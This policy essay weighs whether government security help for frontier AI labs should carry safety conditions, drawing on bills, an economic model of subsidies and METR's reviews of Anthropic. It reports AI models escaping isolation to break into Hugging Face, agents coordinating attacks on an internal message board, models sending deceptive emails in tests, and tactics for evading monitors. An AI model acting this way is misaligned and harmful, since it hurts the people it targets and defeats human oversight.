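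Conner's evidence is mostly the sequence of events. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. According to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), they were offline worldwide for 18 days. On June 26 OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news." On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. Conner thinks OpenAI limited its initial launch because it had seen what happened to Anthropic.

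The government also appears to have partly taken over the choice of early users. Anthropic and OpenAI each had a program that gave selected organizations early access to models with strong hacking abilities. In July, CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was now dictating who could take part (summarized in Constantin 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*).

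Critics with quite different politics have reached the same view. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says that events by late June had confirmed its author's prediction, made when Trump signed the order, that it would work as an involuntary licensing regime. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that officials were creating a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors.

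There are other possible reasons for the labs to cooperate. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces." *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that technology companies were also pitching ideas to keep their federal contracts. Conner himself accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but even a justified restriction can work like a license. After June, any lab planning to release a powerful closed model had good reason to think the government could stop it.

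The system lacks some features of a normal licensing system, such as public criteria. According to Axios, one person involved said the government in effect expects a company to know when it is building a frontier model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. It recommends that independent, federally funded research centers check the assessments, and that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. These changes would also matter for conditions on support, because a lab cannot easily plan to meet a standard it is not allowed to read.

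### Calls for more help

Before the June order, Rosen and Covino proposed more generous security support in *After Mythos*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They want the White House, the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and CAISI to speed up technical standards for high-security data centers. They also propose a small pilot that would run models under advanced protections, to test whether this is feasible and find out what it costs. The NSA, which already works with other industries to detect threats, would offer the same voluntary service to labs and the data centers that hold their weights.

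The memo attaches no safety conditions to any of this help. It separately recommends that AI companies voluntarily commit part of their computing power to automating safety and security research. It also recommends at least $84 million a year for CAISI, which would start testing for loss of control over AI systems.

Rosen and Covino do not explain what would persuade a company to give up computing power it could use to build or sell products. The NSA's help would be an obvious offer. The White House would have a part in both efforts, so it could make that help conditional on the company giving up computing power, without creating a new body. This link is an inference from the memo, which does not recommend it.

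CSET had similarly kept its proposals on security help and safety separate in 2025. It wanted agencies to share threat intelligence and their experience running secure facilities, because companies "need not take on these challenges alone." It also wanted labs to publish how they intend their models to behave and to show whether they follow their own safety frameworks. If labs did not do so voluntarily, CSET proposed legislation and did not suggest withholding the intelligence.

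In their November essay, Feldman and colleagues appeal to the president, but a successor could revoke an executive order as easily as Trump revoked Biden's. They also see lab security as a national responsibility, which makes bargaining harder because labs would be unlikely to believe a threat to leave them unprotected.

### Duties imposed by law

Members of Congress are working on mandatory rules for labs. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals as of December 4, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones.

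- **FRONTIER Act.** When Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July, it required large developers to undergo independent audits and provide transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Trahan has since revised it. The new version is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards.
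- **MONITOR Act.** Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues remark that this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does.
- **SAFE AI Act.** This discussion draft comes from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of the measures would take 18 months to start.

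The core duties in these proposals, as Hashim and colleagues describe them, would apply to a lab whether or not it took public help. If one of the stricter bills passed, safety conditions on security support would matter mainly for safety measures the law didn't require.

The executive branch has also started to ask for safety work. In October the White House unveiled a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). By early December it had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors. The June order does not require such audits or offer security help in exchange for them.

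The European Union also relies on legal duties. Its AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators, whether or not a government helps protect those providers.

Britain, like the United States, tests models. In July its AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol internet access and switched off key safeguards. Nolan reports that the models took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, including sending deceptive emails. Results like these are valuable for safety, but neither the British testing nor the EU's reporting duty is a trade of security support for safety commitments.

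### Market access for testing

The current American arrangement looks more like market access in exchange for testing than security help in exchange for safety commitments. Labs give officials early access to their models and some control over who uses them first. OpenAI also let the government influence its launch date. In return, the labs mainly get a clear path to release. They may also gain an advantage over competitors, since some developers of open models told Nolan they fear customers will prefer "government-approved" closed models.

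The threat of losing customers cannot be the only reason labs cooperate, because OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to testing in 2024, about two years before the Commerce Department forced any model offline. The events of June gave labs more to lose by refusing.

Control over release also gives governments little influence over models that a lab keeps for its own use. Rosen and Covino point out that internal models are often more capable than public ones, and that CAISI's agreements seem to be designed for models that companies intend to release. NIST says CAISI has tested some unreleased models, but their developers may have been about to release them. The summer framework seems to have the same gap, since officials reportedly asked for models that were nearly ready to launch.

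A review in the last month before launch could easily come too late to prevent dangerous behavior, which can start much earlier. According to an account that Nolan summarizes, OpenAI researchers traced the Hugging Face attack back to early May, when AI agents working on an evaluation of an unreleased model struggled with their assigned security tasks and began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The notes grew into a kind of message board, where the agents shared partly finished attacks and divided up the work.

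A government's power to block a model's release gives it little influence over a lab that does not plan to release the model. The lab still has strong reasons to keep the model from being stolen, so security support could give the government some influence over internal models.

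## Should the conditions go beyond security?

A government that helps guard a lab's unreleased models could also ask how the lab tests and uses them. Whether it should do so depends on what safety conditions would achieve and how many labs would turn down protection to avoid them. The case for safety conditions is strongest for large support that saves a lab money, such as a subsidized secure data center. It is weakest for help such as a warning about a hacking campaign, because a rival state may steal the model weights of a lab that goes without the warning.

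### What security leaves undone

A lab can keep its weights secret and still lose control of a model. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* gives new details of the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on its models to test their hacking abilities fully. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

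Stronger isolation might have stopped this attack, so security conditions would have had some value. But security-only conditions let the lab alone decide when to run a dangerous test, how closely to watch it and when to call it off. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, wants safeguards to cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases.

Opponents can reply that safety may be very important and still not belong among the conditions for security support. A city gives a chemical plant police protection even when the plant's fire safety needs improvement, and it uses the fire code to require that improvement. Governments could likewise protect labs and regulate them separately.

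That works where a fire code exists, but Congress has not passed comparable safety rules for frontier AI. The comparison also leaves out two ways that tight security can make AI less safe.

Stronger security could also increase secrecy. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Marsh says that SL5 data centers would greatly reduce the risk of theft. But he worries that they would also make it harder for outsiders to see how fast AI is advancing, since "bad security is kind of like transparency." A lab might then use AI to accelerate its own research without the public or the government noticing. A condition requiring the lab to report such progress to officials would restore some of the lost visibility.

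The other is that security gets in the way of safety research. *Implications of the AI security gap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains that much of this research consists of testing training methods on the most capable model available and looking for weaknesses in the systems that monitor it. Researchers need wide access to the model for this, but strong security restricts their access and makes them wait for approval to run experiments or use certain tools. A government that demanded SL5 and nothing else could therefore slow safety research. It could limit the slowdown by requiring the lab to give its safety researchers workable access inside the secure site.

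### Bargaining before the help arrives

A government usually has less bargaining power after it has helped a lab. For example, once a lab has moved its best model into a secure site, a government threat to remove the model is no more credible than a threat to turn it away in an emergency. The government also can't take back some kinds of help. Once intelligence agencies have told a lab how they broke into its network, the lab can fix the flaws and remain more secure even if it later breaks its promises.

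This is a good reason to settle safety conditions early, but governments can still force models offline after release, as Rasser describes the US government doing in June. Early agreement matters most for models that a lab keeps for its own use, which officials cannot easily control that way.

A government can add terms later to support that needs regular renewal, such as threat intelligence. But cutting off the intelligence would still hurt the country as well as the lab. One inference from the bargaining problem is that a better contract would set penalties that leave the protection in place, such as higher rent for the secure site or repayment of a grant.

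### When support frees money for the race

Security support might also help labs build dangerous models sooner. Suppose a lab has budgeted $300 million for security next year, and the government offers it protection worth $500 million. The lab can move up to $300 million of its own money into training larger models. The other $200 million of government support pays for protection the lab would not have bought, so it frees no money.

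The size of this effect depends on the kind of support. A grant for guards and equipment that a lab had already planned to pay for frees nearly its full value for other spending, while a classified warning frees almost nothing because no lab could have bought it. Strict limits on staff access might even take up more of a lab's time than the support saves.

Extra money also buys a less than proportional increase in speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026), an economic model of competing labs, assumes that a lab must quadruple its research computing power to double its pace at a given level of capability. On that assumption, a lab that used the freed money to buy 10 percent more research computing power would move only about 5 percent faster.

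Security could also affect the race by making victory more valuable. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a winner whose weights rivals can easily steal will not stay ahead for long. If the weights are secure, the winner keeps its lead, so every competitor has more reason to try to be first. The post presents this only as a plausible side effect and does not claim that better security does more harm than good.

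Gan obtains a related result for an ideal form of open source, in which every lab publishes its discoveries immediately. No lab can get ahead, and each lab's research advances all of them, so each bears the full danger that its own work adds. In the model, labs then slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Unlike a lab that publishes, a thief gives nothing back, but theft also weakens the incentive to race because it keeps a lead from lasting.

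However, a secure lead can give a careful developer time to work on safety. Marsh notes that a larger American lead over China might allow the United States to spend a larger share of its resources on safety and still stay ahead. But labs are not obliged to use the time for safety. If a government justifies its support by the time it gives a lab, it has good reason to ask the lab to commit to how it will use that time.

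### A model of subsidies and safety

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, studied how public help that makes computing power cheaper might affect safety in a race between developers. Each lab in their model buys computing power and divides it between making its AI system perform better and making it safe. A lab's chance of winning equals its share of the total performance of all the labs. If a disaster happens, nobody collects the prize and every lab suffers a loss.

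Two equations describe what a lab gets for its spending:

p = B·Xp^β

s = A·Xs^α·p^(−θ)

The symbols have these meanings:

- Xp and Xs are the amounts of computing power the lab spends on performance and on safety.
- p is the performance of its system.
- s is the odds that the lab does not cause a disaster. The chance of safety is s/(1+s), so s = 1 means a chance of 50 percent.
- B and A measure how productive the lab is at improving performance and safety.
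- β and α measure how quickly performance and safety rise with spending. At a value of 0.5, quadrupling the spending doubles the result.
- θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. At zero, performance makes no difference to safety. A negative value means that better systems are easier to make safe.

If a lab with A = B = 1, α = β = 0.5 and θ = 2 spends one unit on each activity, then p = 1 and s = 1, and its chance of avoiding a disaster is 50 percent. If it doubles both amounts, performance rises to about 1.41. The extra safety spending alone would also raise s to about 1.41, but the better performance cuts s in half, to about 0.71. The lab's chance of avoiding a disaster falls to about 41 percent, even though it spends twice as much on safety.

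To double its performance spending and keep the chance of safety at 50 percent, the lab would have to quadruple its safety spending. With θ = 0.5 instead, doubling both amounts would raise the chance of safety to about 54 percent. So the effect of extra resources depends heavily on whether more capable systems are much harder to make safe.

This calculation scales the inputs and is not the equilibrium. In the equilibrium, each lab chooses its spending in light of the price of computing power and its rivals' choices, and a cheaper price need not lead it to double both amounts. Jensen and colleagues solved for these choices numerically. They also considered two kinds of danger. In one version any lab can cause a disaster, so if two labs each have a 50 percent chance of safety, the chance that neither causes one is only 25 percent. In the other version, only the winner can cause a disaster.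 They report four main results:

1. When labs are identical, cheaper computing power for all of them makes a disaster more likely if θ is greater than α/β. In the worked case α/β is 1 and θ is 2, so a general subsidy would reduce safety. If θ were below 1, the subsidy would increase it.
2. A large enough subsidy to a single lab can bring the chance of a safe outcome as close to 100 percent as the government likes. The other labs can no longer compete, and the favored lab can afford to concentrate on safety. A smaller subsidy to one lab may do the opposite.
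3. Suppose one lab gets more performance from the same computing power. When safety becomes much harder as performance rises, subsidizing that lab is better than subsidizing its weaker rival, because it relieves the stronger lab of competitive pressure. When θ is low and any lab can cause a disaster, the weaker lab is the better choice. In one case they plot, giving no subsidy at all is safest when θ is very high.
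4. Suppose one lab believes that safety is much harder to achieve than its rival does. If only the winner can cause a disaster, the government should subsidize the more worried lab. If the difference in beliefs is small, helping that lab can reduce safety.

Supporting whichever lab seems most responsible may backfire. Jensen and colleagues also defined a careful lab as one that would suffer more from a disaster, and under many assumptions they found it better to subsidize the less careful lab. A subsidy to the careful lab pushes its less careful rival to cut corners to keep up, and the careful lab may be unable to make up for this. A lab's good reputation is therefore a poor substitute for binding commitments as a condition of support.

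The model's results have been tested at many combinations of parameter values but not proved. In the model, labs choose once, cannot enter or leave the race, and care about performance only as a means of winning a fixed prize. If a lab also values getting advanced AI sooner for its own sake, the second result is no longer strictly true.

The model's biggest limit is that it covers the price of computing power but leaves out security and theft. A grant that frees up money resembles cheaper computing power, so the first result applies fairly well. Preventing theft may have a quite different effect, since it may protect a leading lab's margin over its rivals and leave that lab room to spend on safety. The subsidies in the model also come without conditions. Jensen and colleagues suggest future research on contracts in which a lab commits to a certain level of safety in return for cheaper computing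 power. Their results are a reason to be wary of unconditional subsidies but do not show that safety conditions would work.

### Reasons to stop at security

One argument for narrower terms is that the threat of theft is urgent. In April, Lohn (2026) told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that China's Communist Party seems to treat hacking as one of many tools for acquiring American technology. After the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek's model, The Cipher Brief cited estimates that China was only seven to ten months behind in AI, a gap that one theft could close. If security support has to wait while a government and a lab spend six months negotiating a safety framework, the lab's model weights stay exposed during that time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that with a coordinated effort, developers could make some security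 improvements relatively quickly.

A government could start helping at once and give the lab a deadline for agreeing to safety conditions. This would reduce the delay, but the government would give up some of its bargaining power by helping first. A deadline would work best for support that arrives in stages, with the most expensive stage last.

A second objection is that the agencies that know most about security may be bad judges of alignment. The NSA understands how a foreign intelligence service would break into a data center, but it can't use that knowledge to determine whether a model has picked up a goal its developers never intended. Nobody has a reliable test for this. Officials might approve a plan that looks impressive but achieves little, or insist on a method that researchers have already abandoned.

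CAISI seems a more suitable judge, but it has had trouble keeping leaders. Axios reported that Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, lost the job of director after four days. Marsh lists other obstacles to building expertise in the executive branch, including pay far below the industry's, burdensome management and demands for ideological purity in hiring.

The government could pool the expertise it has. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that NIST, the national laboratories and the defense, intelligence and health agencies jointly set AI hazard levels that cover loss of control as well as weapons and cyberattacks. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* recommends that a government-run AI project have a board of technical experts with legal authority to approve or reject the training of new models. A similar board could judge whether labs were meeting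 their safety conditions. Either arrangement would draw on the same small group of qualified people.

Conditions would be easier to apply if officials could check them without judging alignment. For example, they can see whether a lab let outside testers in, reported an accident or punished an employee who complained. *Radical Optionality* recommends reporting requirements partly because they would help governments develop expertise. On that view, a government's lack of expertise is a reason to begin with modest safety conditions rather than none.

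Supporters of security-only terms can also argue that a narrow deal is more likely to survive an election. Politicians of both parties have reason to protect American AI from foreign spies, but a new administration may see alignment rules as its opponents' project, or change them to suit its own politics.

The evidence for this is thin, since the security standards in Biden's order on federal land lasted no longer than its safety terms. The two sets of terms would be safer in separate documents, because a president could then cancel one and keep the other. Legislation would be safer still. Marsh regards Congress as more stable than the executive branch, where priorities can change every four years.

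Safety terms also now have some support from Trump, who revoked Biden's order. On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with him. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the voluntary accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

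### What happens if labs refuse

The hardest objection to answer is that safety conditions may drive labs away. Labs might not want to slow their research, disclose their plans or accept an official's judgment of their models. A lab that refuses the conditions loses the security support, and the public bears much of the resulting risk.

The September accord suggests that labs will accept at least some safety terms. So do the promises described in CSET's *Beyond Corporate Promises*, which leading AI companies made in Seoul in 2024, to manage severe risks from their models, hold themselves accountable and be transparent with governments and other outsiders. But the accord sets no penalties, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves." A lab that makes promises without consequences might still refuse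 a binding contract under which it could lose a data center.

Security conditions can drive labs away too. In a study of government options, RAND warns that overly strict security requirements could limit innovation and create barriers for small firms. AI Lab Watch, which follows labs' safety practices, points out that every lab's safety policy explicitly allows for the lab abandoning its security plans. This argument depends on how many more labs would refuse if the government added safety conditions to the security ones, which nobody knows.

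Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are four frontier labs. A lab that accepts support has a 2 percent chance of a theft in any year, and a lab without support has a 10 percent chance. Suppose also that the risks are independent, so a theft at one lab does not change the chance of a theft at another.

If all four labs accept, the chance that none suffers a theft is 0.98⁴, or about 92.2 percent, so the chance of at least one theft is about 7.8 percent. If two labs refuse because of the safety terms, the chance of no theft is 0.98² × 0.90², or about 77.8 percent, and the chance of at least one theft rises to about 22.2 percent.

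| Labs that accept support | Labs that refuse | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 7.8% |
| 3 | 1 | 15.3% |
| 2 | 2 | 22.2% |
| 0 | 4 | 34.4% |

On the same numbers, if negotiations left all four labs without support for six months, the chance of at least one theft in that time would be 19 percent, compared with about 4 percent if they had support from the start.

The safety conditions would be justified only if they prevented at least as much harm at the two labs that accepted as the two refusals cause. Each refusal adds 8 percentage points to one lab's yearly risk of theft. If a serious accident with a misaligned model were as harmful as a theft, the conditions would have to cut the yearly risk of an accident by 8 points at each lab that accepted. If an accident were ten times as harmful, they would have to cut it by only 0.8 points. People who disagree about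 safety conditions may therefore agree about how labs would behave and differ only about how harmful an accident with a misaligned model could be.

The example favors safety conditions because it leaves out which labs would refuse them. A lab that already spends heavily on safety would find the terms easy to meet. The most reckless lab would find them burdensome, and if it stayed out, it would have neither the protection nor the safety duties. Safety conditions might thus attract the labs whose behavior they would change least. The example's assumption of independence is also unrealistic, since a spy agency that finds a flaw in software used by several labs could steal from all of them.

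### Basic help for everyone

A government could avoid much of this problem by dividing its support into two tiers. Any frontier lab could receive basic support, such as threat intelligence, test attacks and help with vetting, if it accepted security conditions like fixing flaws that testers found. Larger support, such as places in secure data centers, grants and tax relief, would also require safety commitments. Faster permits could go in the larger tier, although IFP's Special Compute Zones would offer them in return for security alone.

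Suppose basic help reduces a lab's yearly risk of theft from 10 percent to 4 percent, and the full package reduces it to 2 percent. If two labs accept the full package and two take only the basic help, the chance of at least one theft is 11.5 percent. That is higher than the 7.8 percent if all four accept the full package, but about half the 22.2 percent if the two holdouts get no help. The safety conditions would also need to reduce accident risk by less to offset the added risk of theft. If accidents and thefts were equally harmful, cutting accident risk by 2 percentage points at each fully participating lab would be enough.

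The division also fits the concern about racing. A lab cannot buy most of the basic help, so receiving it frees little money for training. The larger support covers costs that a lab might otherwise have to pay, so it resembles the subsidies that can reduce safety in the model by Jensen and colleagues.

With two tiers, better basic help gives labs less reason to accept the safety terms. In the example, the larger package reduces a lab's risk of theft by only 2 more percentage points, and few labs would take on serious obligations for that alone. The larger tier would have to attract them with money, speed or scarce sites, and it would appeal least to labs that could pay for their own facilities.

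An emergency could also weaken the distinction between the tiers, because the government would probably admit a model to a secure site even if its developer had refused the safety terms. Labs that expected this would have less reason to sign beforehand, unless the emergency terms were at least as demanding as the ordinary ones.

Even the basic tier should include one safety term. If the government's security conditions restrict access to a lab's best model, they should also require the lab to keep the model available to its safety researchers. This would be a small burden on the lab and would offset the harm that restricting access might do to safety research.

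### Safety duties by law

Legislation is a more complete solution because labs cannot refuse it. If the law required every frontier lab to meet certain safety duties, the government could give all of them security support with only security conditions attached. In the example, all four labs would have the protection and the safety duties, and the chance of theft would stay at 7.8 percent.

Illinois has already put safety and security duties into a single law, the AI Safety Measures Act, which Nee describes in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*. The governor signed the act on July 6, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. It imposes safety and transparency obligations on large frontier developers and requires them to protect their model weights against theft, tampering and unauthorized access.

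A rule that binds every lab also has an advantage in a race. In Gan's model, a single lab that slows down achieves much less, because its rivals slow only part of the way. A condition on support would have the same weakness if only one or two labs accepted it. Audits such as those in the September accord might lower risk, but they would not slow the race, because each lab would still gain as much as before by speeding up.

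Gan illustrates the difference with a scenario in which three racing labs face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If every lab had to devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety, up from 5 percent, the chance would fall to 53.6 percent. If all the labs instead moved at the pace best for them jointly, it would fall to 4.1 percent. The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and is not an estimate of the real danger, so the exact percentages mean little. But the comparison suggests that safety conditions would leave much of the danger in place if they did nothing about speed. A limit on speed would be hard to impose through a deal that any lab could decline.

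Law has its own disadvantages. Regulators would need the same scarce expertise as officials supervising conditions, and no lab could escape their mistakes. Jensen and colleagues describe earlier research by Han and colleagues on taxing unsafe AI development and subsidizing safe development. Both can reduce risk, but only taxes can go too far and suppress useful innovation. A condition on support resembles a subsidy in this respect, because a lab can decline the support if the terms are foolish. Conditions are therefore a sensible way to try out demanding or unproven safety measures before a legislature imposes them on every lab.

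Safety laws also affect what conditions on support can achieve. A condition that repeats a legal duty has no additionality, because the lab would have done the same thing without it. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), OpenAI's June blueprint would write safety laws from California, New York and Illinois into federal law and prevent states from making their own. If Congress did this, safety conditions on support might become one of the few ways left for government to ask labs for more.

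Duties that every lab should meet belong in law, but a government that wants to act now cannot count on such a law being in place. The White House is considering whether to make the September accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. In the meantime, the government could use two-tier support to protect every willing lab and require safety commitments only from those that want the most expensive help.

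## What could a lab be required to promise in a safety framework?

Most leading labs already have a safety framework, so a government that made one a condition of support would be asking for something familiar. The benefit to the government would depend on the terms. Publishing a framework is easy for a lab, but having to get permission before weakening it would limit how the lab could respond when a rival pulled ahead.

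### From threshold to safeguard

A framework connects a dangerous capability, a way to test for it, and the safeguards that a model with that capability needs. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) shows how this works for biological weapons. The company considers help with known chemical and biological weapons separately from help with new ones. It tests models with uplift trials, which compare how well people do relevant tasks with and without the model. Its safeguards include filters that block dangerous biological requests. In a reply to a critic, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company has strong biological safeguards because some of these trials gave concerning results.

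Tests are often inconclusive. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for weapons of mass destruction. The company added filters and tightened protection of the model weights.

Misalignment doesn't fit this pattern as well, because nobody has a reliable test for it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) instead argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe undetected misalignment is unlikely, and that the company's safeguards would probably limit the harm. Those safeguards include monitoring how staff use the models, running models in isolated environments, reviewing code changes and securing the weights. So on misalignment, a lab mostly promises to make a convincing argument, which is harder to enforce than a promise to pass a test.

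### Paying for promises already made

Safety frameworks often include security commitments, so a government may support a lab in exchange for something the lab has already promised. Suppose a lab's framework commits it to reaching SL3 before it trains its next model, and the government then helps it reach SL4. Only the step from SL3 to SL4 is new. If the government counts the whole improvement as the lab's side of the bargain, it credits the lab again for its promise to reach SL3.

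Helping a lab with security measures it has already promised may still be worthwhile because, as AI Lab Watch found, labs' policies leave them room to abandon their security plans. A government could reasonably offer support in exchange for a firmer promise. But it should record what the lab had promised before negotiations began, and ask for something extra in return for help with those measures.

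### Four conditions and how to detect a breach

A government could ask for any of four things, each of which would restrict a lab more than the one before.

| Condition | Evidence of a breach | How a lab could comply and still avoid the point |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | No document, or one that leaves out a required topic | Write it so vaguely that nothing would break it |
| Follow it | Dated records showing that the lab used or released a model before a required test or safeguard was in place | Decide that the model has not reached the threshold |
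| Accept outside review | Refused or late access, a blocked publication, or deletions outside the agreed categories | Choose a friendly reviewer or a narrow question |
| Do not weaken it without notice or consent | A comparison of versions that reveals an unannounced change | Keep the wording and interpret it more loosely |

A government that requires labs to publish a safety framework could start from the five components that CSET identifies in the emerging consensus of industry and experts: identifying risks, setting thresholds for intolerable ones, evaluating models, researching safeguards and governing the process. This checklist would catch an incomplete framework but not a vague one. Ajeya Cotra, who works on outside investigations of AI labs, thinks vagueness is the larger problem. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies' claims about losing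 control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove, and that labs and investigators first need to publish far more evidence.

Checking whether a lab follows its framework should be easier, provided the lab keeps good records. An auditor could compare the date when staff first used a model with the dates of the tests and security upgrades that had to come first. Employees may also report a broken commitment. Deciding whether a model reached a threshold is harder. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, disagreed with Anthropic about this. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk was low but finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A contract should therefore name who decides such disputes, because a lab that decides for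 itself can avoid a breach by judging its own model leniently.

### What the law already requires

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, already covers much of the first two conditions. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased model weights. If a developer materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

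The law requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors but, as signed, does not require an outside audit. A developer can also weaken its framework without anyone's consent.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 after a deal to bring it closer to California's law, also requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315, the AI Safety Measures Act, will add further duties in 2027. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), its June blueprint for writing these state laws into federal law, also recommends that an independent firm audit each year whether a large developer follows its own safety framework.

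Companies can choose whether to sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, but signing is a way to show that they meet binding duties in the AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter must write a framework, give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy and explain later changes, though the public may see only a summary. They must also have qualified outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, unless a comparable model has already proved safe or they can't find suitable evaluators.

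A funding condition that only required a lab to publish a framework and follow it would therefore add little for a company that California's law already covers. It could still give the lab a stronger reason to comply, because losing a place in a secure data center would hurt far more than a $1 million fine. It could also add requirements that the law lacks, most importantly regular outside review and a say in changes before the lab makes them.

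A funding condition could also specify which of a lab's safety documents it covers. Besides the RSP, Anthropic has a "frontier compliance framework." Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, calls it weaker than the RSP and objects that it has no binding provisions on models the company uses internally. Amodei defends it as necessary for flexibility, according to Mowshowitz. Whatever Anthropic's motives, a law that punishes broken promises gives a company reason to promise less in the document the law covers. A support contract could avoid this by naming the stronger document.

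### What an outside reviewer can establish

METR's October review of Anthropic shows the value and limits of outside checking. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's argument that, as of July 15, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe. They relied on the internal version of the August report and did not have wider access to the company. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions before publication.

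They agreed that the risk was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably have revealed a high risk. The fullest secondary account, a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026) titled *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, describes a flaw in how Anthropic judged whether a model could evade the company's internal monitoring. Anthropic used a benchmark of covert abilities that left out some tactics, such as persuading the monitor that a harmful action was legitimate. Such tactics later appeared in real incidents.

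The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, showing worrying behavior and how the monitoring had responded. These convinced them that the monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested, and that the risk of a model sabotaging safety research was higher. They urged Anthropic to publish four of the withheld items and to have testers attack the whole monitoring system to find gaps.

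A reviewer can thus find a bad argument and compare public claims with private evidence. But a reviewer cannot establish from a company's report that its safeguards work, since the report leaves out any incident the company failed to notice. If a contract had required a reviewer to agree that the risk is low, Anthropic would have met that condition in the October review, despite the doubts about its methods. A better contract would require the lab to carry out each recommendation by a deadline or explain publicly why it had not.

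An earlier review had a similarly mixed result. In May, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. It found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected the claim on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence.

Anthropic has since given outside reviewers more access. In October it began giving six METR staff roughly the same access as its own risk team, except to customer data, legally privileged material and, usually, model architecture. 春夏冬 reports that Anthropic gave up its veto over what the METR staff publish. Anthropic can still make them remove certain kinds of confidential information and has the final say on what qualifies, but METR may say publicly whether a deletion was justified.

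Greater access has not made much more evidence public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. A government could reduce this problem by requiring labs to show the unredacted evidence to officials with security clearances, but independent scientists still could not check it.

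The reviewer's independence also matters. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has social ties to lab employees, too few staff, and authority that Anthropic can withdraw at any time. A funding condition would help with the last problem, since a lab that dismissed its reviewers would lose support, but it would do nothing about the social ties or the staff shortage.

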